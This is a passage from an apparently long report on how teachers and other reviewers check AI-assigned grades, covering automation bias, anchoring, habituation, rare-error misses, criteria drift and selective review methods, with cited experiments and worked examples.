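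The label's effect is small compared with the error that remained under both labels. When the 5 was too harsh, the average teacher's grade was still about half as far from the deserved grade as the 5 was, even though the checklist made the right grade almost obvious. When the 5 was too generous, about 60% of the error remained. Dolan (2026), in *Teachers say they distrust AI but still accept its harsh grading mistakes*, reports that teachers corrected generous grades "equally well" under both labels, but the corrections were poor under both.

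However, seeing the 5 may not have caused all of the remaining error. Some teachers may dislike giving anyone 2 out of 10, or may not think that the five answers deserve equal weight. Every teacher in the experiment saw a 5, so we can't tell how much the suggested mark itself changed their grades. The experiment is still good evidence about the AI label, because only the label differed between the groups being compared.

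The paper's main text also doesn't give an approval rate, because it reports the average gap but not how many teachers left the 5 unchanged. An average gap of 1.58 points could mean an approval rate of 53%, if everyone else gave exactly 8, or zero, if everyone gave about 6.4. The average gap therefore can't show that the AI label "substantially reduced the likelihood of correction", as Monash Business School's *AI blind spot*, an article from a co-author's university, states.

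The setting was also unusually simple. Each teacher graded one exercise, no real student received the grade, and the typical participant finished the survey in about seven minutes. Goulas and colleagues note that in real grading, ambiguity, time pressure and fatigue could make teachers rely more on the AI or more on their own judgement.

The same researchers registered a trial that includes the missing group, *How Context Shapes Teachers' Use of AI Grading* (Goulas, Megalokonomou and Sotirakopoulos, 2025). They planned to have about 500 teachers grade without any suggestion, 500 with an AI-suggested grade, and 500 with the same grade plus a short rationale. Some of the suggestions would be wrong. The trial's end date was January 2026, but its registry entry lists no results.

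Goulas, Megalokonomou and Tajali (2026), in *Teacher Biases and AI*, registered a larger trial with a planned 3,000 teachers. A third would mark a handwritten script without AI, while others would have an AI assistant designed to give either fair or harsh advice. The trial had an end date of July 2026, and its entry lists no results either.

### Trust in the system

One explanation for the harsh-mark result is that teachers see strictness in a machine as a sign of competence. After grading, the Greek teachers rated whoever had supposedly given the 5 on ability, intent, fairness, responsibility and how easy the reasoning was to follow. Goulas and colleagues then used mediation analysis, which estimates how much of an effect passes through an intermediate factor, such as a teacher's opinion of the grader.

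For harsh marks, perceived ability accounts for an estimated 73% of the label's effect and perceived responsibility for a little under half. These shares overlap, so they can't be added. The other three ratings played no significant part. For generous marks, teachers' lower ratings of the AI on each of the five measures went with closer correction of its mark.

The explanation relies on perceived ability, but the paper's statements about it conflict. The paper says that the AI label went with higher perceived ability when the mark was harsh, but also that teachers rated the human grader's ability higher than the AI's in both the harsh and the generous case. If teachers thought the AI was less able, and tend to keep harsh marks from graders they consider able, perceived ability should have *narrowed* the gap under the AI label. The main text doesn't resolve this.

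The timing of the ratings is another weakness, because a teacher who had just kept a low mark may have rated the grader more highly to justify the decision. Goulas and colleagues call the mediation results suggestive.

The label had its clearest effect on harsh marks among humanities teachers (0.53 points), teachers who rated themselves highly on technology (0.49), those under 51 (0.46) and those with a postgraduate degree (0.44). The effect was small and not statistically significant among science and mathematics teachers, teachers who rated themselves lower on technology, older teachers and those with only a bachelor's degree.

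This evidence of a difference between the groups is weaker than it looks. The confidence intervals for younger and older teachers overlap, for example, and the paper advises caution about such comparisons. The results don't justify picking reviewers by age, but they do count against assuming that the teachers most comfortable with technology will be best at catching its mistakes.

Beck and colleagues provide better evidence about trust, though not from grading. They paid 2,784 online workers to check greenhouse gas figures that an AI had supposedly extracted from tables in company reports. The researchers had prepared the figures themselves, so they knew which were wrong. Each participant checked ten figures, and the results cover the last seven, four of which were wrong.

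About a week before the task, 1,230 of the participants answered questions about their attitudes to AI and automation. Those with more favourable attitudes accepted more wrong figures and were less accurate overall. The sceptics caught more errors but also rejected more correct figures. Attitudes to AI predicted performance better than demographics did.

This finding and the Greek experiment's can both be true. Teachers in the Greek experiment rated the AI poorly and still deferred to its harsh marks. Rigissa Megalokonomou, one of the researchers behind it, told Dolan that "Distrust didn't make them more vigilant", but that observation is about teachers on average. It doesn't show whether the most distrustful teachers corrected more than their colleagues did, which is the comparison Beck and colleagues made. Teachers as a group could distrust AI grading and defer to it too much, while the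 most sceptical among them still catch the most errors.

### The effort of a correction

Changing a score takes more work than approving it, so a tired reviewer has a reason to let a doubtful score stand.

Beck and colleagues randomly required half of their participants to enter the right figure whenever they rejected one. The others only had to say that it was wrong. Participants who had to enter corrections rejected fewer figures and missed more errors. They also rejected fewer correct figures, so their overall accuracy was slightly higher, at 68% compared with 66%. This difference was no longer significant once the researchers accounted for other differences between participants.

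The extra work therefore discouraged reviewers from making bad changes as well as good ones. If the AI grades very accurately, a little extra work might prevent more mistakes than it causes, but if the AI grades poorly, it would leave many wrong scores uncorrected.

Schools that want to learn from overrides need teachers to record why they changed a mark, but asking for a reason only after a change makes approval even more attractive. Beck and colleagues suggest that one group could judge whether the AI's output is right and another could correct the items the first group flags. A school without the staff for that could also ask for a short reason for some approvals.

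The researchers also offered half of the participants a bonus of £0.75, on top of their £1.95 fee, if they finished in the most accurate 10%. The bonus had no meaningful effect, perhaps because it was too small or too hard to win, or because participants were already doing their best.

Early mistakes by the AI didn't make participants more cautious. The first three figures were all wrong for half of them and all right for the other half, but both groups handled the remaining seven about equally well. However, ten figures is a short task, and a teacher who uses the same tool for a term has much more time to form an opinion of it.

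Some errors seem to survive because reviewers don't understand them. Participants corrected 82% of figures with errors such as two confused digits, and about 77% of those taken from the wrong year or emissions category. They corrected only 31% of the figures that broke the rules for what should count, even though those rules were on the screen. Similarly, a teacher might notice that a total is wrong but miss that the model misapplied one of the rubric's conditions.

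Telling reviewers to slow down may not stop them from approving wrong scores. Participants spent about as long on wrong figures (54 seconds) as on correct ones (55 seconds). Those who took longer over the whole task caught more errors, but they also rejected more correct figures.

### The pull of a visible number

Unlike trust and effort, anchoring can affect a careful reviewer who has no particular faith in the AI. The exam studies described earlier found that senior examiners moved towards another person's marks when they could see them, apparently without reading any faster. Anchoring can't explain why the AI label mattered in the Greek experiment, because everyone saw the same mark of 5. It could account for some of the error that remained under both labels, but we can't tell how much without a group that saw no mark.

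If people drift towards a number they can see, forming a judgement before seeing it should help. Yan (2026) tested this in *Independent judgment before viewing generative AI recommendations reduces susceptibility to misleading advice*, with 240 trainee teachers at a Chinese university. They read classroom scenarios and chose a teaching plan and a reason for it. One group recorded their choices before seeing the AI's recommendations, another saw the recommendations first, and a third group worked without AI. Half of the recommendations were misleading.

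When the recommendation was misleading, trainees who had committed to an answer first had 1.9 times the odds of choosing the experts' plan and reason, and about 60% lower odds of copying the bad recommendation completely. When the recommendation was good, the two groups did not differ significantly, although the estimate was slightly worse for those who committed first. The trainees were choosing teaching plans rather than grading, and Yan cautions that the experiment doesn't isolate one psychological cause. Trainees who had to answer first may have read the scenario more carefully.

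In *Finding Talent in the Age of AI*, Awuah, Krenk and Yanagizawa-Drott (2025) tested the same order of work in a trial with job applications, a task much closer to essay marking. They worked with a non-profit that recruits graduates to teach in rural schools in Ghana. Its 697 applicants each wrote six short essays, which evaluators graded from 1 to 5 against a rubric. For nearly half of the applications, the evaluator graded each essay, then saw GPT-4's grade and entered a final one.

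Evaluators' grades matched the AI's on 36% of essays before they saw the AI's grades and on 47.7% afterwards. When their first grade differed from the AI's, they changed it 28.5% of the time, usually by about one point, and their final grade still differed from the AI's in 80.6% of cases.

The AI's grade still influenced the evaluators, but apparently less than the first marks influenced the exam re-markers. By the rough formula from the previous section, the evaluators adopted the visible grade on about 18% of essays, while the re-markers adopted the first mark on a third to two-fifths of exam scripts. The people and the work were different, so this can't prove that committing first reduced the AI's influence, but it is consistent with Yan's result.

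This order also had a drawback in the trial. Evaluators knew in advance which applications would come with an AI grade, and they spent about 10% less time on those before entering their own grade. A reviewer's first grade is a weaker safeguard if they rush it because they expect the AI's help. The whole process still took 13% to 17% longer than grading without AI, mostly because evaluators reconsidered when the AI's grade differed from theirs.

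Evaluators changed their grade in 62% of cases when GPT-4's was lower than theirs, but in only 23% when it was higher. This resembles the Greek teachers' deference to a harsh AI, but a simpler explanation is that GPT-4 was the more generous grader, so a lower grade from it gave evaluators good reason to look again. It gave a higher grade than the evaluator on 56% of essays and a lower one on only 8%.

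A number can affect grading even when it isn't a suggested mark. In *Automation bias in teachers’ evaluation of student writing* (Du, Liu and Xian, 2026), 214 university teachers evaluated the same course paper alongside a report from a fictitious AI detector. Teachers who saw a detection rate of 87% scored the paper and rated its logical structure lower than those who saw 7%. The researchers describe the number as a possible anchor, but a high detection rate also gives teachers a reason to suspect the student, so the lower scores may reflect suspicion more than anchoring.

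### Who answers for the score

A reviewer might also approve a wrong score because someone else seems responsible for it. If a university has bought the grading tool, tested it and told staff to use it, a teaching assistant may reasonably feel that the university has vouched for the tool's marks. But the university may be counting on the assistant to catch the errors.

This is plausible, but there is little evidence for it in grading. The best evidence comes from the Greek experiment, where perceived responsibility accounted for part of the AI label's effect. But teachers were rating the grader who had supposedly given the 5, not how responsible they felt for their own decision. The responsibility rating also has the same problem as the ability rating, since teachers generally rated the AI lower.

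The experiment didn't vary who was responsible for the final grade, and no teacher had to defend a grade to a student. It therefore can't show whether making a named teacher responsible, as many policies do, leads that teacher to catch more errors.

### When reviewers change correct scores

Reviewers who resist the AI can make the results worse too. In *AI Knows Best?*, Chen, Li and colleagues (2025; not the team that built the CoGrader prototype) asked 47 trained tutors and 48 online workers who were not tutors to judge whether a tutor's praise for a student was effective, for example because it recognised the student's effort instead of just saying "good job". GPT-4 supplied a label for each response, and the researchers chose the items so that 80% of the labels were right.

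Participants also judged some responses without seeing a label, which makes it possible to separate errors the AI caused from errors people would have made anyway.

| Share of judgements | Tutors | Non-tutors |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong where the AI was wrong, label hidden | 52% | 54% |
| Wrong where the AI was wrong, label visible | 66% | 76% |
| Wrong where the AI was right, label hidden | 25% | 22% |
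| Wrong where the AI was right, label visible | 21% | 13% |
| Correct overall, label hidden | 70% | 71% |
| Correct overall, label visible | 70% | 74% |

Where the AI was wrong, people did badly even without seeing its label, so these were probably difficult cases. Seeing the wrong label raised the error rate by a further 14 percentage points for tutors and 22 for non-tutors. Non-tutors followed the AI more often than tutors did, whether it was right or wrong. Because it was usually right, they were more accurate overall than the tutors, though less accurate than the AI alone.

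These figures imply that tutors kept about 77% of the labels they saw and non-tutors kept about 84%. Of the labels they kept, 17% and 18% respectively were wrong, hardly better than the 20% error rate without review. About 70% of the labels that each group overrode had been right.

The paper presents this as a difference between experts and novices, but the tutors were 22 years old on average and did no better than the online workers when neither group had AI labels. The study is therefore better evidence about people who trust their own judgement than about people with unusually good judgement. Experienced examiners might have better reasons for overriding the AI.

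Written explanations made people defer to the AI more without making them significantly more accurate. When the AI gave its reasoning along with the label, tutors' error rate rose from 66% to 75% where the AI was wrong, and fell from 21% to 16% where it was right. Non-tutors changed in the same directions. In this study, the rationales mainly made people more likely to agree with the AI, although many grading tools show them to help teachers check scores. They also added several seconds to judgements that otherwise took about six or seven.

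The Ghana trial shows that overriding a good model can make results worse. The non-profit randomly assigned each applicant's essay to be scored by an evaluator alone, an evaluator with AI assistance, or GPT-4 alone. Applicants who scored high enough could attend an interview day, where new assessors evaluated them without knowing how their essays had been scored.

About 21% of applicants eventually received an offer when an evaluator graded their essays alone, and the rate was about 17 percentage points higher when GPT-4 graded them alone. Evaluators with AI assistance did not do significantly better than those working without it.

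GPT-4's generous grading sent more people to interview, which explains part of its advantage. But when Awuah and colleagues compared the top 50 or so applicants under each method, about 49% of those GPT-4 ranked highest got an offer, compared with 32% of those ranked highest by evaluators alone. Doing well at an interview doesn't prove that an essay's grade followed the rubric, so the trial can't show how many overrides were mistakes, but it suggests that the evaluators often rejected useful advice.

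One reason was that evaluators applied a standard that wasn't in the rubric. Their final grade was about eight percentage points less likely to match GPT-4's when a detector classified the essay as AI-written, although the non-profit had not told them to mark such essays down. A teacher who suspects that a student used AI may well want to investigate, but an override made for that reason is weak evidence of whether the model applied the rubric correctly.

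Evaluators also disagreed with each other. Two who graded the same essay independently gave it the same grade only 44% of the time. Much of what looked like resistance to the AI was probably the ordinary disagreement between any two graders.

Correct output can look wrong to a reviewer who doesn't know the subject well enough. In the study by Beck and colleagues, one of the AI's figures came from a BlackBerry report and was correct, but confirming it required knowing about two ways to count emissions from purchased electricity. Only 21% of participants handled it correctly.

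Lopes, Kubrusly and colleagues (2026), in *Improving Medical Assessment Validity with Generative AI*, found a similar problem among people with relevant experience. Four professors used an AI tool to classify medical exam questions by the kind of thinking they required. In an earlier test, the tool had agreed with an expert on 95% of questions. When the professors overrode it, their classification was right only 29.4% of the time. This is a very rough estimate because only four professors took part, and in some of these cases the professor and the AI may both have been wrong.

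Some overrides that break the rubric are deliberate and defensible. Teachers in the Greek survey wrote that they consider illness, learning difficulties and family circumstances when grading. If a teacher raises a correct 5 to a 6 because the student missed two weeks of lessons while in hospital, the change counts as a false rejection under a strict comparison with the rubric. Whether the 6 is a mistake depends on what the school wants the grade to measure.

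Reviewers find it hard to approve fewer wrong scores without changing more correct ones, and vice versa. Suppose a model gets 50 of 1,000 scores wrong, and teachers catch half of those errors but also change 2% of the correct scores. They fix 25 scores and spoil 19. The school then trains them to be more sceptical, and they catch 70% of the errors but change 5% of the correct scores, so they fix 35 and spoil about 48. A manager could easily take the rise in the override rate, from 4.4% to about 8.3%, as proof that the training worked, even though the teachers now spoil more scores than they fix.

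## How approval changes over repeated rounds

An approval rate usually changes over repeated rounds. If teachers at a school approve 85% of an AI's scores in September and 95% in June, the tool may have improved, as the school will probably conclude, but the rate could also have risen for other reasons.

"A year of use" can involve two kinds of repetition. One teacher may approve hundreds of scores from a model that never changes, so only the teacher's habits can change. Or a team may revise the rubric or prompt after each batch, so the AI and the standard may change too. Many schools will do both at once.

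In September the AI gives the street essay a 5, and the teacher raises the mark to 6. In June the AI marks a very similar essay, and the teacher approves the score. Approval might rise in this way for four reasons.

- **The AI has improved.** The essay is worth 6, and the AI now gives it 6.
- **The teacher justifiably trusts the AI more.** The AI still gives a 5, which was right all along. In September the teacher assumed that a machine would be harsh and added a mark, but has since checked enough scores to stop doing so.
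- **The teacher checks less.** The AI still gives a 5, which is still too low, but the teacher no longer reads closely enough to notice.
- **The standard has moved towards the AI.** The AI still gives a 5. After seeing hundreds of its scores, the teacher now thinks that an essay like this deserves one.

The log records an approval in all four cases. Even when the approval rate rises a lot, we can't tell from the rate alone whether the model improved or the checking got worse.

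### Evidence from code review

No published study seems to follow the same teachers or examiners as they approve AI scores over a term or a year. *The Psychology of Learning from Machines* (2026), a paper on AI in education, lists the effect of long exposure on automation bias among the questions that still need research.

The closest study comes from software development. *Habituation at the Gate* (Yu, Jia and colleagues, 2026) examined how people review code that AI agents write for public projects on GitHub, a site where programmers share and discuss code. Reviewers can approve a proposed change, request revisions or only leave a comment. The study follows 400 people who each reviewed at least ten proposals, for a total of 11,429 reviews over about seven months in 2025.

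| | First tenth of each person's reviews | Last tenth |
|---|---|---|
| Approved | 27.9% | 42.4% |
| Requested changes | 11.2% | 5.6% |
| Only commented | 60.9% | 52.0% |
| Comments on specific lines, per review | 1.01 | 0.79 |

These approval rates include comment-only reviews in the total, so they look low for code that often ended up in use. Among reviews that either approved the code or requested changes, the approval rate rose from about 71% to 88%.

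When Yu and colleagues split each reviewer's record into an earlier and a later half, approval rose from 30.1% to 36.8%, but only 52% of reviewers became more approving. Another 28% became less approving, and the rest did not change.

Yu and colleagues tested several other explanations, including that reviewers had become more lenient about all code. To check this, they also collected 11,415 reviews of human-written changes to the same projects. In January 2025, reviewers approved human-written code more often than AI-written code (37.8% compared with 30.7%). By June, approval of human-written code had fallen to 29.1%, while approval of AI-written code reached 41.7% in July. General leniency is therefore an unlikely explanation.

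The typical size of the AI's proposals stayed about the same, so approval probably didn't rise because they became smaller and easier to approve. If one company's agent had improved, approval should have risen mainly for that agent. But among people who reviewed more than one agent, approval rose by a similar amount for Copilot, Devin and Codex, between 8.7 and 9.8 percentage points. It fell for Cursor, but that estimate is based on only ten reviewers.

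A further analysis suggests that approval rose with a reviewer's experience and not with the date. This is less convincing, because each reviewer gains experience as time passes, and the typical reviewer did only 17 reviews, which makes the two effects hard to separate.

The study's main gap is that it does not measure code quality over time. All four agents received updates during 2025, so their code may have improved. That would explain why approval rose for AI-written code but not for human-written code, and why it rose for several agents at once. Developers may also have given more of the easy work to AI and kept the hard work for people, which would raise approval of AI-written code and lower approval of human-written code.

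Yu and colleagues think the fall in comments favours habituation, meaning that reviewers respond less after repeated exposure. Comments on specific lines fell by 22%, and the reviewers whose approval rose most tended to cut their comments most. They argue that if reviewers had simply gained justified trust, they would have approved more code but inspected it just as closely. But the number of comments is a poor measure of inspection, because a reviewer can read every line of good code and have little to say about it. Better code would therefore also produce more approvals and fewer comments.

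The typical wait between a proposal and its review rose from 3.9 to 13.5 hours, but this includes time in the queue. A reviewer could leave a proposal there for 13 hours and then read it for one minute, so the increase doesn't show whether reviewers spent longer reading.

Habituation plausibly explains these results, and schools should take it seriously. Teachers may be more prone to it than programmers, because programmers sometimes discover a bad approval when the software breaks, while a teacher who approves a wrong score may never hear about it unless the student complains. However, teachers in the Washington pilot told Tian and colleagues that students scrutinised the AI's evaluations for fairness and clarity, which led the teachers to check and revise them.

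### When errors become rare

A model that makes fewer errors can be harder to supervise. Psychologists have found that people miss a larger share of the targets they are searching for when targets are rare, which they call the low-prevalence effect. *Intrinsic motivation and false feedback reduce the low prevalence effect* describes the original experiment, by Jeremy Wolfe and colleagues. People missed 7% of targets when a target was present half of the time, and 30% when one was present 1% of the time.

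Specialists also miss more when what they are looking for is rare. In *If You Don't Find It Often, You Often Don't Find It*, Evans, Birdwell and Wolfe (2013) slipped 100 mammograms into the normal work of a hospital's breast-screening service over nine months. Half of the 100 showed cancer, but they were added so slowly that cancer appeared in only about 1% of all the mammograms the radiologists saw. The radiologists missed 30% of the cancers in the added mammograms. Later, six of the radiologists read the same 100 mammograms in one session and missed 12%. All six found seven of the 15 cancers that the service had missed.

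The two settings also differed in that the radiologists knew the later session was a study. Evans and colleagues argue that motivation probably doesn't explain the result, because radiologists should try harder when they think a real patient's health is at stake.

Even when errors are fairly common overall, reviewers may miss an unusual type. In *The ultra-rare-item effect*, Mitroff and Biggs analysed millions of searches from a game in which players looked for illegal items. According to the Association for Psychological Science's *Super Rare Items Are Most Likely to Be Missed*, players spotted 92% of items that appeared more than 1% of the time, but only 27% of those that appeared less than 0.15% of the time. Similarly, a teacher who often corrects the AI's grades by one mark might still miss the one essay in a thousand where the AI ignored the second page.

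Teachers can miss a larger share of errors without missing more errors. If 100 of 1,000 scores are wrong and teachers miss 12% of them, 12 wrong scores reach students. If a better model gets 10 of the 1,000 wrong and teachers miss 30% of those, three wrong scores reach students. Students are better off with the better model, although teachers now fix only seven scores instead of 88.

*The role of feedback in the low-prevalence effect* (Caruso, Fox and colleagues, 2026) combined 62 comparisons from 29 publications on visual search. When targets were rare, people could distinguish them from other items about as well as when targets were common, but they wanted more evidence before reporting one. This shift was large, though small studies tended to report bigger effects, which may have exaggerated the average. It is uncertain how well these findings apply to grading.

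The shift was also stronger when people learned after every answer whether they had been right, because they could see from this feedback that targets were rare. Teachers who approve AI scores seldom get such feedback, so the effect may be weaker for them.

The effect could even reverse. Caruso and colleagues describe experiments in which people sorted items into categories without feedback. As one category became rarer, people widened it to include items they would previously have left out. A teacher who no longer sees any badly wrong scores might similarly start changing scores that are merely debatable. Reviewing a grade involves both searching and categorizing, since the teacher has to find what the AI overlooked in the essay and then decide whether the score falls within an acceptable range.

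Another explanation for the misses is that people stop paying attention. In *Low prevalence targets are primarily missed due to mind wandering*, Dewis, Hout and colleagues (2026) had 60 people search for targets that were present 10% or 50% of the time, and they attribute most of the misses to mind wandering. If that is also true of grading, shorter sessions should help. If teachers instead need too much evidence before they call a score wrong, a short practice batch with many errors might help more. In work that Caruso and colleagues cite, a short period of frequent targets, with feedback, made people more willing to report them, and the change lasted after targets became rare again.

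Neither remedy is certain to work. *Reducing the low-prevalence effect with probe trials* describes the effect as stubborn and tests an approach similar to placing seeded errors among real scores.

Reviewers can also become less watchful because a machine behaves predictably. In *Performance consequences of automation-induced 'complacency'* (Parasuraman, Molloy and Singh, 1993), 40 people steered and managed fuel in a flight simulator while an automatic system watched for malfunctions, and they had to notice when that system failed. In some sessions the system's reliability stayed constant, either high or low, and in others it switched between the two every ten minutes. After about 20 minutes, people with the constant system were substantially worse at noticing its failures.

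People with nothing else to do were very good at noticing the failures, however reliable the system was. This suggests that a teacher who approves scores between lessons, with emails arriving, is more likely to miss errors than one who has set aside an hour for the job. Experience alone probably won't solve the problem, since a later analysis, *Complacency and bias in human use of automation*, concludes that experts become complacent too and that simple practice does not prevent it.

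Early mistakes by the AI may not keep reviewers alert either, since they made no difference in the short experiment by Beck and colleagues.

### Revising the rubric between rounds

When a team revises its rubric or prompt after each batch, a rise in approval is more likely to reflect real improvement. *LLM-based Automated Grading with Human-in-the-Loop* (Li, Chu and colleagues, 2025) describes GradeHITL, a research system that shows how such revision can work.

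GradeHITL starts with a rubric and a set of answers that experts have graded. GPT-4o grades the same answers, and the software collects those where the two grades differ. The model then writes questions about unclear parts of the rubric, such as the meaning of a technical term. A human expert answers the questions linked to the model's least confident grades, and another model answers the rest. The software tests each question and its answer on more graded work, and keeps the pairs that lead to correct grades.

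Next, the model uses the answers to work out why it made its mistakes and writes extra rules for applying the rubric. It can't alter the rubric's original text, because Li and colleagues wanted to preserve the experts' intentions, but an extra rule can still change what earns a mark. For example, a rule that "a clear heading counts as evidence of structure" would let more essays meet the street essay's organisation criterion without changing its wording.

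Li and colleagues tested GradeHITL on answers to six questions about teaching mathematics, which experts had graded on a three-point scale. They held back a fifth of the answers for the final test.

| Method | Average accuracy over the six questions |
|---|---|
| GPT-4o with a simple prompt | 62% |
| Automatic revision, with no expert answers | 80% |
| GradeHITL, using randomly chosen questions and answers | 80% |
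| GradeHITL, using the questions and answers it learned to select | 82% |

Most of the improvement came from automatic revision. The expert's responses added about 2.5 percentage points, and only when the software selected which responses to use. That gain is roughly one more correct grade on each question's test set of about 46 answers. With such small test sets, the benefit of asking the expert is uncertain.

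The study also can't show what happens over many rounds of human advice, because the expert took part in only one. The software then revised the rules several times by itself.

The testing method is more useful to a school than the exact gain. Two experts had graded every answer, with a third to settle disagreements, and the software measured each version of the rules against those grades. The measured accuracy didn't depend on anyone approving the new scores, so tired or trusting reviewers can't explain the increase. A team that measured each round by its approval rate couldn't rule out that explanation.

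Even expert grades can mislead a team that reuses the same test answers every round. If the team tries 20 prompts and keeps the one that does best on 46 answers, it will partly be choosing the prompt that happens to suit those 46. It needs new answers graded by experts to check that prompt.

### Criteria drift

Looking at a model's output can change what people want from it. *Who Validates the Validators?* (Shankar, Zamfirescu-Pereira and colleagues, 2024) calls this criteria drift. People need criteria to grade outputs, but grading also helps them work out what those criteria are.

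In one study, nine professionals who build products with language models used a tool called EvalGen to judge how well a model had picked out the names of people, companies and other things from tweets. They rated individual outputs as good or bad, and the tool chose automatic checks that agreed with their ratings.

Five of the nine participants changed their criteria while grading. They added criteria when they saw kinds of failure they hadn't anticipated, and they reinterpreted old ones to fit what the model tended to do. One participant said, "I think it's hard to know until you see it". For example, two participants at first failed any output in which an extracted name was not a proper noun. After seeing more outputs, both wanted to require only that *most* of the names be proper nouns. An output with four proper nouns and one ordinary word would fail under the original rule and pass under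 the new one, so the pass rate could rise even though the model had not changed.

Changing the criteria is often reasonable. Shankar and colleagues note that instructors also update their rubrics as they grade and discover common errors. If a student solves a problem by a valid method that the rubric doesn't cover, the fair response is to change the rubric and re-grade the earlier work, rather than refuse the marks for the sake of consistency.

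A change in a teacher's standards is harder to defend when it follows the AI's scoring patterns instead of the students' work. For example, the AI might keep giving full marks for organisation to any essay with headings. The teacher corrects these scores for a week, then begins to accept headings as a reasonable sign of organisation. By the end of term, the teacher approves all of these scores, and students whose essays flow well without headings get lower marks than they would have at the start of term.

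The study by Shankar and colleagues is good evidence that people's criteria can change while they review AI output. It is only suggestive evidence that AI scores would pull teachers' standards towards those scores, because it did not test this. Its participants judged the AI's own answers, not its grades for students' answers, and a single session with nine people can't show how a teacher's standards change over a year.

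Sticking to the original criteria can also produce ratings that don't reflect what the rater thinks. One participant twice gave an output a bad rating to be consistent with earlier ratings, not because the output seemed bad. A school faces the same choice about whether to keep its criteria when its teachers change their minds halfway through a set of essays. It can keep the old standard until the set is finished, or adopt the new one and re-mark everything, but it can't directly compare approval rates from before and after the change because they measure different things.

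### Using approved scores in the next round

Approved scores can be reused as training data. A school could put some of them in the prompt as examples of correct marking, or a company could train its next model on thousands of them. Several participants in the EvalGen study wanted to reuse their ratings in this way. This can work well when a person has judged the examples independently, but it is circular when the model proposed the scores and the reviewers only accepted them.

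Imagine that a model marks 1,000 essays and gets 100 of them wrong, all because it undervalues essays that make their case through a story. Teachers correct 40 of these and approve the other 60. They leave the 900 correct scores alone. The school now treats all 1,000 final scores as correct and uses them to compare two models:

| | Matches the school's final scores | Actually correct |
|---|---|---|
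| The old model, with the same fault | 96% | 90% |
| A perfect model | 94% | 100% |

The old model matches the teachers' final scores on 960 essays, the 900 it scored correctly and the 60 where teachers missed its errors. The perfect model matches on 940, the same 900 and the 40 that teachers corrected. The school counts it as wrong on the 60 essays where teachers approved a mistake, so it would choose the worse model. This happens whenever teachers miss more of a model's errors than they correct.

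Training a new model on these scores could also preserve the fault. Of the 100 essays in the data that argue through a story, 60 have marks that are too low and 40 have the right marks. A model that learns the more common pattern will undervalue all essays of this kind. In the next round, teachers may find its scores familiar and approve even more of them.

Research on medical images provides some evidence that reviewers' errors carry over into models. In *Managing Cognitive Bias in Human Labeling Operations for Rare-Event AI*, Epping, Caplin and colleagues (2026) studied people labeling white blood cells as cancerous or not. In one experiment, 10% of the cells were cancerous, and students missed 51% of those. The majority vote of seven students had a slightly higher miss rate, because majority voting amplifies a mistake that most people make.

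Epping and colleagues then ran a field experiment on a commercial labelling platform where 20% of the unlabelled cells were cancerous. Contributors also saw practice images with known answers. They missed fewer cancerous cells when half of the practice images showed cancer than when only 20% did. The researchers also asked people for probabilities instead of yes-or-no answers, and used the practice images to correct the group's tendency to underestimate cancer. Models trained on the corrected labels detected cancerous cells better than models trained on the uncorrected ones.

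The labellers in that study did not see an AI's suggestion first, so the study does not measure the circular effect of approvals. But it suggests a remedy, which is to add answers that don't depend on the process being corrected. In grading, these would be blind marks. A school can still use approved scores as examples if it records whether each mark was blind, a correction or only an approval, and keeps a set of blind-marked essays out of all prompts and training sets.

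### Telling the four reasons apart

A school that wants to know why its approval rate rose needs evidence from the beginning of the year as well as the end. In September, it could have several teachers blind mark a sample of essays and keep those marks. It could also measure how many known errors its reviewers catch and how many correct scores they change. If it repeats the measurements in June, using the September marks as the standard, each reason should leave a different pattern:

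| Why approval rose | AI's agreement with the September blind marks | Known errors that reviewers catch | Correct scores that reviewers change | Teachers' new blind marks for the September essays |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The AI improved | Higher | Same | Same | Same |
| Reviewers justifiably trust it more | Same | Same | Fewer | Same |
| Reviewers check less | Same | Fewer | Probably fewer | Same |
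| The standard moved towards the AI | Same | Fewer of the AI's typical errors | Little change | Closer to the AI's scores |

Justified trust and less checking are the easiest to confuse, because reviewers change fewer scores in both cases. They differ in whether reviewers still catch wrong scores. A school that measured only how often its teachers changed correct scores would see an improvement either way.

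A change in the teachers' own standard is the hardest to detect, because they may check every essay carefully and believe that the AI is right. The school can look for it by having them mark old essays again blind, provided they don't remember the essays or the AI's scores. If their marks have changed, the school can ask examiners who have never used the tool to mark the same essays, to help it decide whether the new standard is better.

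The school can also mix some stored AI scores from September into the June reviews without telling the teachers which they are. If teachers approve many more of the September scores than they did in September, at least part of the rise comes from a change in the teachers or their standard. If they approve the new scores much more often than the old ones on similar work, the AI has probably improved by the teachers' current standard. The same design would help with code review, where reviewers could judge early and late proposals from the same agent in random order.

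Several of these reasons may apply at once. If a model update halved errors just as teachers began to skim, the repeated measurements would show better agreement with the September marks but a smaller share of known errors caught. The school could then keep the new model and give teachers more time to review.

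## When only some scores go to a reviewer

A school can also give teachers more time for each score by sending them fewer scores. In selective review, software estimates the model's confidence in each score, releases the high-confidence scores and sends the rest to a person. Of 200 essays about closing a main street, the teacher might see only 40.

The simplest way to estimate confidence is to ask the model how sure it is. According to *Calibrating LLM Confidence for Automated Assessment* (2026), this is practical as long as the threshold suits the model. If a model almost never reports confidence below 80%, a threshold of 50% would send the teacher almost no scores.

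The system in *CHiL(L)Grader* (Raikote, 2026) automatically scored 35% to 65% of short answers in three datasets, with a quadratic weighted kappa of at least 0.80. Kappa was 0.35 lower for the answers it held back, so it mostly held back the ones that needed review.

### Scoring each answer 20 times

Another approach is to score the same answer repeatedly and see how much the scores vary. Korthals, Akrong and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Reliable LLM Grading Through Self-Consistency and Selective Human Review*, call their version SURE. They tested it at the University of Amsterdam on 46 students' answers to 130 questions from a programming course. Each answer could earn 0, 0.25, 0.5, 0.75 or 1. SURE works as follows:

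1. The model scores an answer 20 times.
2. The software takes the most common score as the mark, and the share of runs that gave this score as the certainty.
3. If the certainty is below 70%, a person marks the answer. Otherwise the software releases the mark.

For example, if 14 of the 20 runs give an answer a mark of 0.75, the certainty is 70% and the software releases the mark. If only 13 do, the answer goes to a person.

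The researchers set the threshold using the first of the course's five assignments. For each of 56 setups, they found the threshold that best balanced catching wrong scores against flagging correct ones, and the median was 70%. They then applied it to the other four assignments. They also tried pooling the scores of three small models, so that disagreement between models would also lower the certainty.

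Three or four people marked each assignment without AI. The table shows how often the final grades fell within the range of these human grades.

| Method, over the last four assignments | Grades within the human range | Largest miss, on a ten-point scale | Marking time saved |
|---|---|---|---|
| Three models pooled, no human review | 26–56% | 3.2 points | All of it |
| Three models pooled, with SURE | 85–91% | 0.4 points | 26–58% |
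| One model (gpt-oss-20b), with SURE | 52–80% | 1.4 points | 78–87% |

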